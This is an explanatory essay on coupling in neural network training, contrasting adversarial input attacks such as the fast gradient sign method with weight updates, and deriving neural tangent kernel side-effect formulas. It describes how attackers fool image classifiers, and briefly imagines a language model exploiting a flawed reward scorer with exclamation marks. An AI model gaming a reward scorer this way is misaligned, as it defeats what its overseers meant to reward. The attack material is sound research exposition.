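# Why one weight update changes a network's outputs on many inputs at once

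## Searching over inputs and searching over weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's answers. Because the network uses the same weights for every input, an adjustment meant to improve one answer usually changes others too, a side effect called coupling. Coupling doesn't arise when someone attacks a trained network by altering a single picture, because the weights stay the same and so do the outputs for all other pictures.

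Attacking a network by altering a single picture is easy, and the resulting answers are often absurd. Training uses much the same mathematics, yet it seems rarely to produce a network that behaves normally except for an absurd answer on one input. One proposed explanation is coupling, meaning that a weight update changes the network's outputs on many inputs at once. The two procedures have most of their steps in common, so judging this explanation requires a fairly exact account of what they share.

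### Gradients, updates and averages

We can write the network as f(x; w), where x is the input and w is the list of weights. For an image classifier, x is a list of pixel values and the output is a list of scores, one per category, which a final step turns into probabilities. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values. The list w is usually much longer. ResNet-101, for example, has 44.5 million weights. It is one of the classifiers that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

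Training also needs a loss, L(w; x, y), a number that is large when the network's output for x is far from the correct label y and small when it is close. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope gives the change in the loss per small nudge to that weight. A single update step moves every weight a little way downhill:

w′ = w − η · ∇_w L(w; x, y)

Here ∇_w L is the gradient and η is a small positive number, the step size.

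One example is not enough to train on, so the quantity that training improves, the training objective, is normally an average over many:

(1/N) · Σᵢ L(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Suppose the loss on one example has a slope of +3 with respect to some weight, and the loss on a second example has a slope of −1. The average slope is +1, so the update decreases the weight, which lowers the loss on the first example and raises it on the second. In practice, each step averages over a small random batch rather than the whole dataset, but the examples in the batch still share one set of weights.

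The loss also has slopes with respect to the input x, and the same routine that computes its slopes with respect to the weights can compute these. For an image, they show how the loss changes when a pixel gets slightly brighter. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay about attacks on image classifiers, points out that the property that lets engineers adjust a network until it classifies an image correctly also lets an attacker adjust the image until the network gets it wrong.

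### The panda

An input attack holds the weights fixed and changes one input until the network gives a wrong or extreme output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported that deep networks are vulnerable to such attacks. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make the network assign a chosen wrong label, and they succeeded for every sample they tried on every network they studied. Their search required a lot of computation, and it was unclear why it worked.

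The first clear account came a year later from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their method, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

δ = ε · sign(∇_x L(w; x, y))

The attacker computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. The altered picture is x + δ.

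*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives an example using a photograph of a panda and GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time. The network labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the perturbation alone, which looks like coloured static, "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. When 0.007 times the perturbation was added to the photograph, the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A change of 0.007 is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and the two photographs look the same to a person.

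Goodfellow and colleagues explain how such a small change can have such a large effect using a linear score, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the products. If there are n inputs, the weights have average magnitude m, and every input moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε·m·n. With 150,528 inputs, an ε of 0.007 and an average weight magnitude of 0.01 (invented for illustration), the rise is about 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and shift the score by something like 0.03. Real networks are not linear, but their designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because such parts are easier to train.

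The experiments fit this account. The one-step attack with ε = 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The direction of a change to the input matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues found that a classifier still got 51% of digits right under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, while targeted changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

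Defences have improved since but have not closed the gap. The main one is adversarial training, which attacks the training pictures at every step and trains the network on the results. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it to reach 46% accuracy under their strongest attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed the defended models on a public leaderboard whose entries run to 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model there scores 93.6% on untouched pictures and 75.28% under attack. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, thirty defended models average 73.12% on untouched pictures and 46.69% under attack.

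Attackers also don't have to limit themselves to tiny changes. Reznik and colleagues searched the pictures that an image generator can draw for ones that two defended classifiers would confidently label differently. Because the two classifiers disagree about every such picture, at least one of them must disagree with any given viewer, so their own scores are not very informative. Better evidence comes from 17 other defended classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with human viewers 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement among the viewers themselves.

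### The same function, a different variable

Lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, write the two searches out one after the other. In the notation used above:

Training: choose w to make (1/N) · Σᵢ L(w; xᵢ, yᵢ) as small as possible.

An adversarial attack holds the weights w fixed and searches for a change δ to the input x that makes the loss L(w; x + δ, y) as large as possible, where y is the correct label and no entry of δ is larger than ε in magnitude.

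The loss function is the same in both lines. In code, the two searches can differ in only a few settings. For example, a University of Toronto course exercise turns off gradients for the weights of AlexNet, an early image classifier, turns them on for a random image, and then passes the image to an optimiser of the kind normally used to train networks.

Adversarial training needs both searches at once, and Mądry and colleagues fit them into one formula:

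min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(w; x + δ, y) ]

The search for δ is inside the average and the choice of w is outside it, so each picture gets its own δ but all the pictures share one w. An attacker who alters the panda picture leaves the photograph of a bus unchanged, whereas a trainer who changes the weights because of the panda also changes the function that processes the bus.

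The two lines also differ in their goals. The attack raises the loss on one case and training lowers an average, so a comparison between the panda and ordinary training changes both the variable and the goal. An intermediate case helps to separate them. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reports a successful search for a single small δ that fools a classifier on most natural images when added to them. This was still an input attack, because the weights were fixed, but all the images shared the same δ, just as they share the same weights. So sharing a variable across inputs doesn't by itself prevent exploits when the search is looking for errors.

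Gradients are convenient for finding these inputs but not essential. Reznik and colleagues used an evolutionary search that never computes a gradient. It draws a handful of candidates, scores them and moves the next candidates towards the better ones. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used both evolution and gradients to make images that mean nothing to a human viewer but that networks label as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, is therefore a little too strong in claiming that there is basically one way to make such inputs, gradient descent.

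### Isolated exploits and extreme ones

An exploit is a way to score well on a measure without doing what the measure's designers meant to reward. GoogLeNet's gibbon score is supposed to be high for images of gibbons, but the altered image of a panda also gets a high score.

An exploit is isolated if it changes a network's behaviour on only one input or a very small set of inputs. Suppose a training set contains one photograph of a dog labelled "cat". A network has an isolated exploit if it calls this photograph a cat, with ordinary confidence, and gets all other dogs right. Its training loss goes down although it has learned nothing about cats, and nobody looking at its scores would notice anything odd.

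An exploit is extreme if its score or output lies far outside the range seen on ordinary inputs. The panda is a marginal case, because a probability cannot exceed 100% and a good photograph of a gibbon might also get 99.3%. The raw scores behind the probabilities have no upper limit. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten 4 progressively further along the attack direction and plotted the raw score for each digit. The scores changed almost linearly, and the predictions became very extreme as the image stopped resembling a digit.

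That exploit was extreme but not isolated. The wrong answers held over a wide, unbroken stretch of the line, and the authors report that an attack direction found for one picture tends to work on others. They also found more errors with almost no searching. When given 10,000 images of random noise, one of their networks confidently identified 98.35% of them as digits.

The same combination could occur in training. For example, an automatic scorer used to reward a language model might happen to add a point for every exclamation mark. A model that fills all its answers with exclamation marks would then score far higher than any human writing, and it would do so on every prompt.

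Editing one picture leaves the network's answers to all other pictures unchanged, but the weakness behind the panda example is widespread. Szegedy and colleagues described their adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets", which suggests rare flaws scattered among good behaviour. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected that description, and later evidence mostly supports them. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The attacks ended in many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues point out that such methods could still miss a rare point with a much higher loss.

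The counterpart in training would be a weight change that makes the network label this one panda photograph a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, without changing its outputs on the other photographs. One part of the question is whether training produces such changes. The other is whether it produces extreme outputs or scores of any kind, including those that appear on every input. An explanation for one part may not work for the other.

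There are two main answers. The first is that coupling prevents isolated exploits, because a weight change large enough to produce a wild answer on one input would also disturb the answers on many others and make the average worse. The rival answer is that attacks and training optimise different things, whether they change inputs or weights. An attack pushes a score as far as it will go, whereas ordinary training fits outputs to examples. This distinction is central to a dispute over why image generators draw normal human faces.

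The comparison between searching over inputs and searching over weights depends on four empirical questions. The first is what a network produces when its weights are trained on a single problem, with no other examples in the average to constrain them. The second is how much an update made for one input changes the outputs on others in real networks, which for a small step depends on the neural tangent kernel. The third is how hard it is to make the weights hold one odd answer without changing the answers around it. The fourth is what happens to an exploit that works on many inputs at once, since coupling might not stop it and could even help it spread.

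## How an update made for one input changes the output on another

Suppose a trainer takes one gradient step to improve a network's output on an input, u. A short calculation gives the approximate size and direction of the resulting change in the output on another input, o, which the step did not use.

### Deriving the formula

To keep the algebra simple, let the network have a single output number, f(x; w), such as the raw score for "gibbon". The trainer takes the usual step:

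w′ = w − η · ∇_w L(w; u, y)

The loss on u depends on the weights only through the output f(u; w). By the chain rule, its gradient is a product of two things:

∇_w L(w; u, y) = s(u) · ∇_w f(u; w)

Here s(u) is the slope of the loss with respect to the output at u. It is negative when the output is too low, because raising the output would then reduce the loss. If the loss is half the squared error, s(u) is the output minus the target. The output gradient at u, ∇_w f(u; w), lists the slope of the output with respect to each weight.

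When the weights move a little, the output at o changes too. To estimate the change, we multiply each weight's slope at o by the distance that the weight moved, and add up the products:

f(o; w′) − f(o; w) ≈ ∇_w f(o; w) · (w′ − w)

The dot between the two lists is an inner product, which means exactly this multiplying and adding. Putting the trainer's step in place of w′ − w gives the formula:

change in f(o) ≈ −η · K(o, u) · s(u)

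K(o, u) = ∇_w f(o; w) · ∇_w f(u; w)

K is the neural tangent kernel, a name from *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018). It measures how strongly a small update made for one input affects the output on another.

In a network with three weights, suppose the output gradient is (2, 1, 0) at u and (1, −1, 3) at o. Then K(u, u) = 4 + 1 + 0 = 5 and K(o, u) = 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. With a step size of 0.1 and a loss slope of −1, the output at u rises by 0.5 and the output at o rises by 0.1. The change in the first weight raises the output at o by 0.2, and the change in the second lowers it by 0.1. The third weight has the largest influence on the output at o, but the step doesn't change it because it has no influence on the output at u.

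In real training, each update averages over many examples, and their effects add up. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (Golikov, 2020) gives the general formula, in which the output at o changes by −η times the average of K(o, xᵢ) · s(xᵢ) over the training examples. An example contributes a lot if the network gets it badly wrong and its gradient overlaps strongly with the gradient at o. The contributions can reinforce or cancel one another.

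The formula is easy to derive but awkward to use. The kernel is a sum over all the weights, which number in the trillions for the strongest networks, and it changes whenever the weights change (Halverson, 2026, *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*).

### When a side effect helps and when it harms

The kernel of an input with itself, K(u, u), is a sum of squares and can't be negative. A small enough step therefore moves the output at u in the direction that lowers its loss, unless the gradient there is zero. The kernel between two different inputs can have either sign.

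Dividing the change at o by the change at u gives the relative side effect:

K(o, u) / K(u, u) = cosine × (length of the gradient at o) / (length of the gradient at u)

The cosine measures how closely the directions of the two gradients match. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. This ratio doesn't depend on the step size or the loss slope. So a trainer can't make an update more selective by making it smaller, because the intended effect shrinks along with the side effect.

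Whether a side effect is welcome depends on what the output at o should be. Multiplying the change in the output at o by the loss slope there gives the change in its loss:

change in L(o) ≈ −η · s(o) · K(o, u) · s(u)

The first-order change in the loss on o equals −η times the inner product of the two loss gradients. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the step also lowers the loss on o, which researchers call transfer. If they point in opposing directions, the step raises the loss on o, which researchers call gradient interference.

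When the kernel between two inputs is positive, an update on one can help or hurt the other, depending on the signs of their loss slopes. For example, a network might output a single score for "dog" on two similar photographs of dogs. If both scores are too low, the loss slopes have the same sign, and a step on one photograph improves the score on the other. If someone has labelled one of them "cat", the kernel is the same but the loss slopes have opposite signs, so each photograph's update partly undoes the other's. Interference is strongest when two inputs have a large positive kernel but different labels. An isolated exploit requires something like this, because the network must give an odd answer to one input and ordinary answers to similar ones.

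In the previous section, two examples had slopes of +3 and −1 with respect to one weight. That weight contributes −3 to the inner product of the loss gradients. If the other weights together contribute more than +3, the total is positive, and the step on one example still lowers the loss on the other.

The kernel's value depends on what happens inside the network. Halverson works it out for a network with one layer of N hidden units. Each unit i computes a weighted sum of the input, hᵢ(x), applies a function σ to it and passes the result on with an output weight vᵢ. The kernel is then

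K(o, u) = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ σ(hᵢ(o)) · σ(hᵢ(u)) + (o · u) · vᵢ² · σ′(hᵢ(o)) · σ′(hᵢ(u)) ]

where σ′ is the slope of σ. The term with σ alone comes from the output weights, and the term with σ′ comes from the weights that act on the input. A popular choice for σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative numbers with zero. With a ReLU, a hidden unit adds to the coupling only if it is active on both inputs.

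If the inputs are also pictures with no negative pixel values, neither term can be negative. The kernel between any two pictures then can't be negative either, so all interference comes from loss slopes with opposite signs. This isn't guaranteed in deeper networks, or in networks whose designers subtract the average brightness from each picture.

*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) proves that if two inputs have identical output gradients, then all the internal activities that affect the output are identical too. The output's slope with respect to a weight is the incoming activity times the slope with respect to the neuron's bias (a constant added to its sum), so dividing the first slope by the second gives the activity. This result supports reading the kernel as a measure of similarity. The theorem assumes that the network doesn't use the same weight in several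 places, which excludes convolutional networks. Similarity in this sense can also differ a good deal from what a person would see as similar.

### A linear scorer with 10,000 weights

The formula is exact for a linear scorer, such as one whose score is the sum of 10,000 products, each a weight times an input entry. Every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and every input entry is +1 or −1. On a random input, most of the products cancel, so scores have a standard deviation of 1 and are rarely more than 2 or 3 away from zero.

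As in Goodfellow and colleagues' account of linear scores, an attacker who moves every input entry by 0.1 in whichever direction raises the score will raise it by 0.1 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 10. That is far outside the ordinary range, but the scores of all other inputs stay the same.

A trainer can get the same result by moving every weight by 0.001, up where the input entry is +1 and down where it is −1. Each weight's change adds 0.001, for a total of 10. The weights change by 10% of their size, just as the input entries did.

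The new weights also apply to every other input. At each position where another input has the same sign as the first, the changed weight adds 0.001 to that input's score, and where the signs differ, it subtracts 0.001. In total, the score shifts by 10 times the cosine of the angle between the two inputs.

| Cosine with the first input | Entries with the same sign | Shift from changing the weights | Shift from changing the first input |
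|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the first input itself) | 10,000 | +10 | +10 |
| 0.5 | 7,500 | +5 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 5,100 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 2,500 | −5 | 0 |

The kernel gives the same numbers. A linear scorer's output gradient is the input itself, so K(o, u) is 10,000 times the cosine. The trainer's change is a gradient step with a step size of 0.001 and a loss slope of −1.

On the first input, the attacker's and trainer's searches are equally strong if each change is measured relative to the size of the numbers it alters. Measured by length (the square root of the sum of squares), the attacker's change is 10 and the trainer's is 0.1, so the weights have a hundred times more influence per unit of length.

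A shift of 5 on a related input is hard to miss because it is five times the usual spread of scores, but a shift of 0.2 could easily go unnoticed. Two random inputs of this kind typically have a cosine of about 0.01, positive or negative, so the shift would be about 0.1 in either direction. If real inputs were as unrelated as random ones, a trainer could produce an extreme score on one input while disturbing other scores almost as little as an attacker would. Coupling can therefore explain the absence of isolated exploits only if the network's gradients for the inputs that matter overlap considerably.

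### Input changes and weight changes inside a layer

The score in this example is a product of weights and inputs, so changing the weights can have the same effect as changing the inputs. Deep networks are not linear, but each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, so this equivalence partly holds for them too. Ma and Ying (2021) use this fact for the first layer in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*.

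Call the first layer's weight matrix W₁, so that the rest of the network receives W₁x. Let b be the gradient of the output with respect to W₁x. Then

gradient with respect to W₁ = b xᵀ

gradient with respect to x = W₁ᵀ b

In b xᵀ, each entry is one entry of b times one entry of x. The factor b appears in both gradients, and from this Ma and Ying obtain an inequality:

‖∇_x f‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W₁ f‖

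The double bars mean length, and for the matrix W₁ they mean the largest factor by which it can stretch a list of numbers. In the linear scorer, the input gradient and the weights each have length 1, and the input and the weight gradient each have length 100, so the two sides are equal.

If tiny changes to a picture can change the output a lot, tiny changes to the first-layer weights can also change the output on that picture a lot. This holds as long as W₁ is not too large and the picture is not too close to all zeros. The reverse doesn't hold, since a network can be sensitive to its weights but not to its input. Ma and Ying point out that most kinds of network have the required product of weights and input in their first layer, including convolutional networks and transformers, the design behind current language models.

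They also compared the two gradients after training a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using various step sizes and batch sizes. Solutions with large weight gradients tended to have large input gradients too. Larger steps and smaller batches tended to make both gradients smaller.

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) observe in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* that the same link exists at each later layer, with that layer's incoming activities in place of x. Their version of the inequality averages over a dataset and compares the input gradient with the gradient for all the weights together. It requires at least one hidden layer and first-layer weights that aren't all zero, and it is informative only if no input is close to zero. They also trained networks of increasing width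 on CIFAR pictures, some with wrong labels. The loss's sensitivity to the input and its average curvature with respect to the weights both rose with width until the networks were just wide enough to fit their training labels, then both fell.

So training can strongly affect a network's outputs on the inputs where an attacker has the most influence. But these inequalities compare gradients at the same input, so we can't use them to predict side effects on other inputs.

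We can get at the side effects by asking what weight change would copy an attack. Suppose an attacker has found a perturbation δ for a picture x. A trainer wants to leave the picture alone and change W₁ by some matrix D so that the rest of the network receives the same numbers as it would under the attack:

(W₁ + D) x = W₁ (x + δ)

*The activity-weight duality in feed forward neural networks* (2022) points out that a fully connected layer has infinitely many solutions, because it has more weights than outputs, and gives an exact expression for the smallest, which in this notation is D = W₁δxᵀ / ‖x‖². *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022) makes a similar argument for small perturbations at each layer of a fully connected network.

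Now apply the altered weights to a different picture, x′:

(W₁ + D) x′ = W₁ (x′ + c·δ), where c = (x · x′) / ‖x‖²

The network now processes every other picture as if the attacker had added the panda's perturbation to it, scaled by c. For a picture of a bus, x′, c depends on how much it overlaps with the panda picture, x. An ordinary gradient step on the first-layer weights, computed from the panda, has the same form, and its effect on the bus at that layer is also proportional to x · x′.

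The overlap can be large even between unrelated pictures. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two pictures of independent, uniform random noise have c of about 0.75, because the products of their pixel values are never negative. Subtracting the average brightness first removes most of this overlap. At later layers, the relevant overlap is between hidden activities instead of pixels, and it may be much larger or smaller.

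This measures how much of the perturbation reaches the bus, but not how much harm it does there. A perturbation made for a panda may have little effect on a bus, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that attack directions tend to work on other pictures too. Universal perturbations work on most pictures. A weight change that copies an attack is therefore likely to cause some errors on other pictures.

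The calculation assumes a fully connected layer. A convolutional layer may not be able to copy every attack, because it uses the same weights at many positions in a picture. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the network receives information only through that layer, since a connection that skips the layer would carry the original picture past the altered weights. D is the smallest weight change that copies the attack on the panda. Some larger changes also copy it and leave the output for the bus unchanged, but a gradient step computed only from the panda doesn't take the bus into account.

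Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, prove a more general result about the whole network. For any input change of length up to γ, some weight change gives the same output, and its length is at most

max over the dataset of (σ_x / σ_w) · γ

Here σ_x is the largest factor by which the network magnifies a small input change in its output, and σ_w is the smallest such factor for a small weight change. In the linear scorer, σ_x is 1 and σ_w is 100, so an input change of length 10 corresponds to a weight change of length 0.1, as before. A matching result covers the reverse case, in which input changes reproduce the effect of weight changes. The proof relies on a Taylor expansion, the same kind of approximation that gave us the kernel, so the theorem is most reliable for small changes. The bound is also useless if σ_w is zero.

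The theorem allows a different weight change for each input. It therefore supports the view that the two searches are equally strong on a single input, but it does not establish how a weight change made for one input affects the others. Conversely, one weight change corresponds to a collection of input changes, potentially a different one for each picture in the dataset.

### Three factors in a language model

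A language model has many outputs instead of one. It predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a raw score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extend the first-order formula to this case. With π(o) for the list of probabilities at o, it becomes

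change in log π(o) ≈ −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u)

G(u) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at u, and it replaces the single slope s(u). Under the usual training loss, it equals the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second token is correct, then G is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the prediction gap. As the model approaches the correct answer, the gap approaches zero, and further updates on that example change the outputs little on any input.

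K(o, u) is now a square table with a row and a column for every token. Each entry is the inner product of one logit's gradient at o and one logit's gradient at u. A step that raises the logit of one token after prompt u can therefore change the logit of a different token after prompt o.

Because probabilities must add up to 1, A(o) subtracts the average logit change at o, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit's change. A token whose logit stays the same becomes less likely if the other logits rise on average.

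To combine these factors in an example, take the G above and suppose that K times the step size is 0.1 for matching tokens and zero otherwise. The logits at o then change by −0.07, +0.08 and −0.01. If the probabilities at o were 50%, 30% and 20%, the probability-weighted average of the logit changes is −0.013, and subtracting it gives log-probability changes of −0.057, +0.093 and +0.003. The new probabilities are about 47%, 33% and 20%, with the third token very slightly more likely than before even though its logit fell.

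Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with handwritten digits. When a network learns that a picture of a 4 is a 4, it also becomes more confident that a picture of a 9 is a 4. The two digits look alike, so the kernel between them is large, and the update for one causes an error on the other.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) notes that when a model trains on an answer of many tokens, the input for each token is the prompt plus the answer tokens before it. One answer is therefore many training examples, each with its own kernel. The paper avoids this complication by analysing only the first token. Ren and Sutherland instead treat the prompt and the full answer as one long input, which they can do because training supplies the correct earlier tokens, regardless of what the model would have written.

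They used the framework to study fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further, usually on a small dataset. Training a model on one answer to a prompt also raised the probability of other answers to that prompt. They suggest that a similar effect explains some false statements by fine-tuned models. A model may answer question A with phrases or facts from its training answer to question B, because learning the answer to B also made those phrases more likely after A. This hypothesis is plausible, but the formula alone can't show that a particular false statement arose this way.

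Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. If DPO runs for too long on pairs that the model did not write itself, even the preferred answers can become less likely. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect.

Softmax alone can produce a small version of this effect. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and a gradient step pushes the third one down. If training could adjust the logits directly, a step of size η would change them by η times 0.80, 0.15 and −0.95, and the log-probabilities by η times 0.185, −0.465 and −1.565. The second token also becomes less likely, although the step was aimed only at the third. The most likely token gains all the probability that the other two lose. If the second token is part of the preferred answer, pushing down a token from a bad answer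 has made the preferred answer less likely too.

For a language model to learn an isolated exploit, then, an update would have to change the likelihood of one answer to a prompt without changing the likelihood of similar answers or the model's outputs on other prompts.

### Where the approximation breaks down

The formula approximates the network's output as a linear function of its weights over one step. The approximation error grows with the square of the step size, so halving a small step cuts this error to about a quarter.

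A toy network with two weights, whose output is a · b · x, shows how the first-order estimate becomes less accurate for a larger step. Both weights start at 1. Raising them by 0.01 changes the output at x = 1 from 1 to 1.0201, close to the first-order estimate of 1.02. Raising them by 1 instead changes the output to 4, but the estimate is only 3. The kernel between two inputs o and u is (a² + b²) · o · u, so this larger step also increases it from 2 · o · u to 8 · o · u. To first order, another gradient step with the same learning rate and the same loss gradient at the output would then change the output on every input four times as much as before.

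The formula for a single small step uses the kernel computed from the current weights, so it still applies if the kernel changes during training. Predicting the result of a long training run from the initial kernel requires the kernel to stay constant. Jacot and colleagues proved that it does in the limit of infinitely wide layers. Their theorem covers fully connected networks with a particular scaling of the weights, random Gaussian starting values, a smooth function at each hidden unit and a limited amount of training. They suspect the smoothness condition is not strictly necessary. In networks of ordinary width, the kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training.

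In the infinite-width limit, each weight barely moves and the network behaves like its linear approximation throughout training. For a squared-error loss, we can then write down the final outputs exactly, and Halverson shows that the trained network matches every training label. The network can therefore fit an odd label despite coupling, even when the kernel is fixed, though the kernel's eigenvalues determine how quickly it fits different patterns.

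Halverson also argues that this limit leaves out feature learning, which is essential. Because the kernel stays fixed, the hidden layers never develop new features, such as units that respond to wheels or fur. In networks that do learn features, two inputs with little coupling at the start may become strongly coupled, or the reverse, and we can't predict such changes from the initial kernel. For example, a network learning to tell 4s from 9s might reduce the coupling between them during training.

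Fine-tuning may be easier to predict than training from scratch. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that Ren and Sutherland found the relative influence of one input on others to be roughly stable while a language model was being fine-tuned. This is a weaker condition than a constant kernel, since all the influences can grow or shrink as long as their proportions stay similar. The 2025 paper also assumes that the proportions resemble those from the model's original training, because fine-tuning takes far fewer steps. It calls this a reasonable hypothesis, but the assumption would need separate testing for a long or aggressive fine-tuning run.

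The kernel in the formula applies to plain gradient descent, but developers commonly train language models with Adam, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size and carries over part of the earlier steps. Weights with larger step sizes then count for more in the inner product, and an update for u can include movement left over from other examples. The outputs are still coupled, but the plain kernel may give the wrong size or even the wrong sign for the coupling.

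## The case that coupling keeps isolated exploits out

Coupling alone can't explain why trained networks rarely contain isolated exploits. The explanation also needs facts about the training objective and about how long training lasts. Put as favourably as possible, it has five premises:

1. Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which lowers an average loss over many examples.
2. Any input that might carry an isolated exploit has a large kernel with many ordinary training inputs, so a step that changes the output on this input also changes the outputs on the ordinary ones.
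3. The ordinary inputs have targets of their own. An odd output there raises the loss, so their gradients oppose the step.
4. A weight change that produces an odd output on one input and leaves the others alone lowers only one term of the average. Training makes such changes slowly, after the changes that many examples share.
5. Training stops before it has made many of these one-input changes.

If all five hold, a trained network should contain few isolated exploits. None of this hinders an input attack, which leaves the weights unchanged.

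The argument applies to odd outputs that the objective rewards, such as a wrong label in the training data or a scorer's mistake on a single prompt. If nothing in training favours an odd output, we don't need coupling to explain its absence. The argument also doesn't apply when no ordinary training example has a large kernel with the odd input, because then no gradient opposes the odd output. An attacker can search among such inputs.

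### A lookup table and a single example

Suppose we replace the network with a lookup table that stores a separate answer wᵢ for each input xᵢ. The kernel between different inputs is then zero. The objective is still a sum over examples:

L₁(w₁) + L₂(w₂) + … + L_N(w_N)

Each term contains only its own entry, so minimising the sum is the same as minimising every term separately. If an automatic scorer misgrades answers to one input, the search over that entry can exploit the mistake as easily as an attacker could, and the other N − 1 terms make no difference. Averaging the terms makes each entry's step N times smaller, but the trainer can undo this by multiplying the step size by N.

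The table also learns nothing about inputs that aren't in it. Coupling lets a network use its training photographs to classify new ones, so a designer can't simply remove it to make exceptions easier to learn.

Suppose we keep the coupling but train on only one example. A step that raises the output on this input also raises the outputs on similar inputs, but the objective doesn't include those outputs. Coupling then makes an exploit less isolated but no less extreme. The argument therefore needs both coupling and an objective that sums over many examples.

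### Two similar inputs with different targets

A small calculation shows how much coupling slows the learning of an exception. Suppose two inputs, u and o, each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.99 with each other. Both outputs start at 0, and training should raise the output on u to 1 while keeping the output on o at 0.

We use half the squared error as the loss on each example, add the two losses, and make the steps so small that training becomes a smooth motion in time, called gradient flow. If e(u) and e(o) are the errors (output minus target), the kernel formula gives

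de(u)/dt = −[e(u) + 0.99 · e(o)]

de(o)/dt = −[0.99 · e(u) + e(o)]

Adding these equations shows that the sum of the errors shrinks at a rate of 1.99. Subtracting them shows that the difference shrinks at a rate of only 0.01. The outputs are therefore

f(u) = 1 − ½ · e^(−1.99t) − ½ · e^(−0.01t)

f(o) = ½ · e^(−0.01t) − ½ · e^(−1.99t)

The table compares this case with a lookup table and with training on u alone. Each cell gives the output on u, then the output on o.

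| | Time 3 | Time 50 | Time 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling, both examples | 0.51, 0.48 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| No coupling, both examples | 0.95, 0 | 1.00, 0 | 1.00, 0 |
| Coupling, u only | 0.95, 0.94 | 1.00, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.99 |

With coupling and both examples, the network quickly learns the average of the two targets and gives almost the same output for both inputs. Its output on o doesn't fall below 0.05 until about time 230. The lookup table gets equally close to its target on u by time 3.

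Larger steps don't help much, because the shared part of the error grows if the step size exceeds 2 divided by the fastest rate. That limit is about 1 here, so the network needs roughly 230 steps or more. With 99 ordinary inputs instead of one, each with a kernel value of 0.99 with the others and with u, the fastest rate rises to about 99 and the largest safe step falls to about 0.02. Raising the output on u to 0.95 then takes at least about 15,000 steps.

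If the target for u is 100 instead of 1, the output on o takes only three times as long to fall below 0.05, getting there at about time 690. But it first reaches about 48 when it should be 0. An extreme exception therefore causes large, visible errors before it becomes isolated.

### Smooth patterns come first

With N training inputs, the kernel is an N by N table. Its eigenvectors are patterns of outputs across the inputs, and if the kernel stays fixed, the error in each pattern shrinks at a rate equal to that pattern's eigenvalue. In the two-input example, the patterns are "both outputs up together" and "one up, the other down", with eigenvalues of 1.99 and 0.01.

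In many networks, the patterns with large eigenvalues are smooth, meaning that the output changes slowly from one input to the next. An isolated spike is a sum of slow and fast waves. A network that learns the slow waves first starts with a low, wide bump over the neighbouring inputs and only later sharpens it into a spike.

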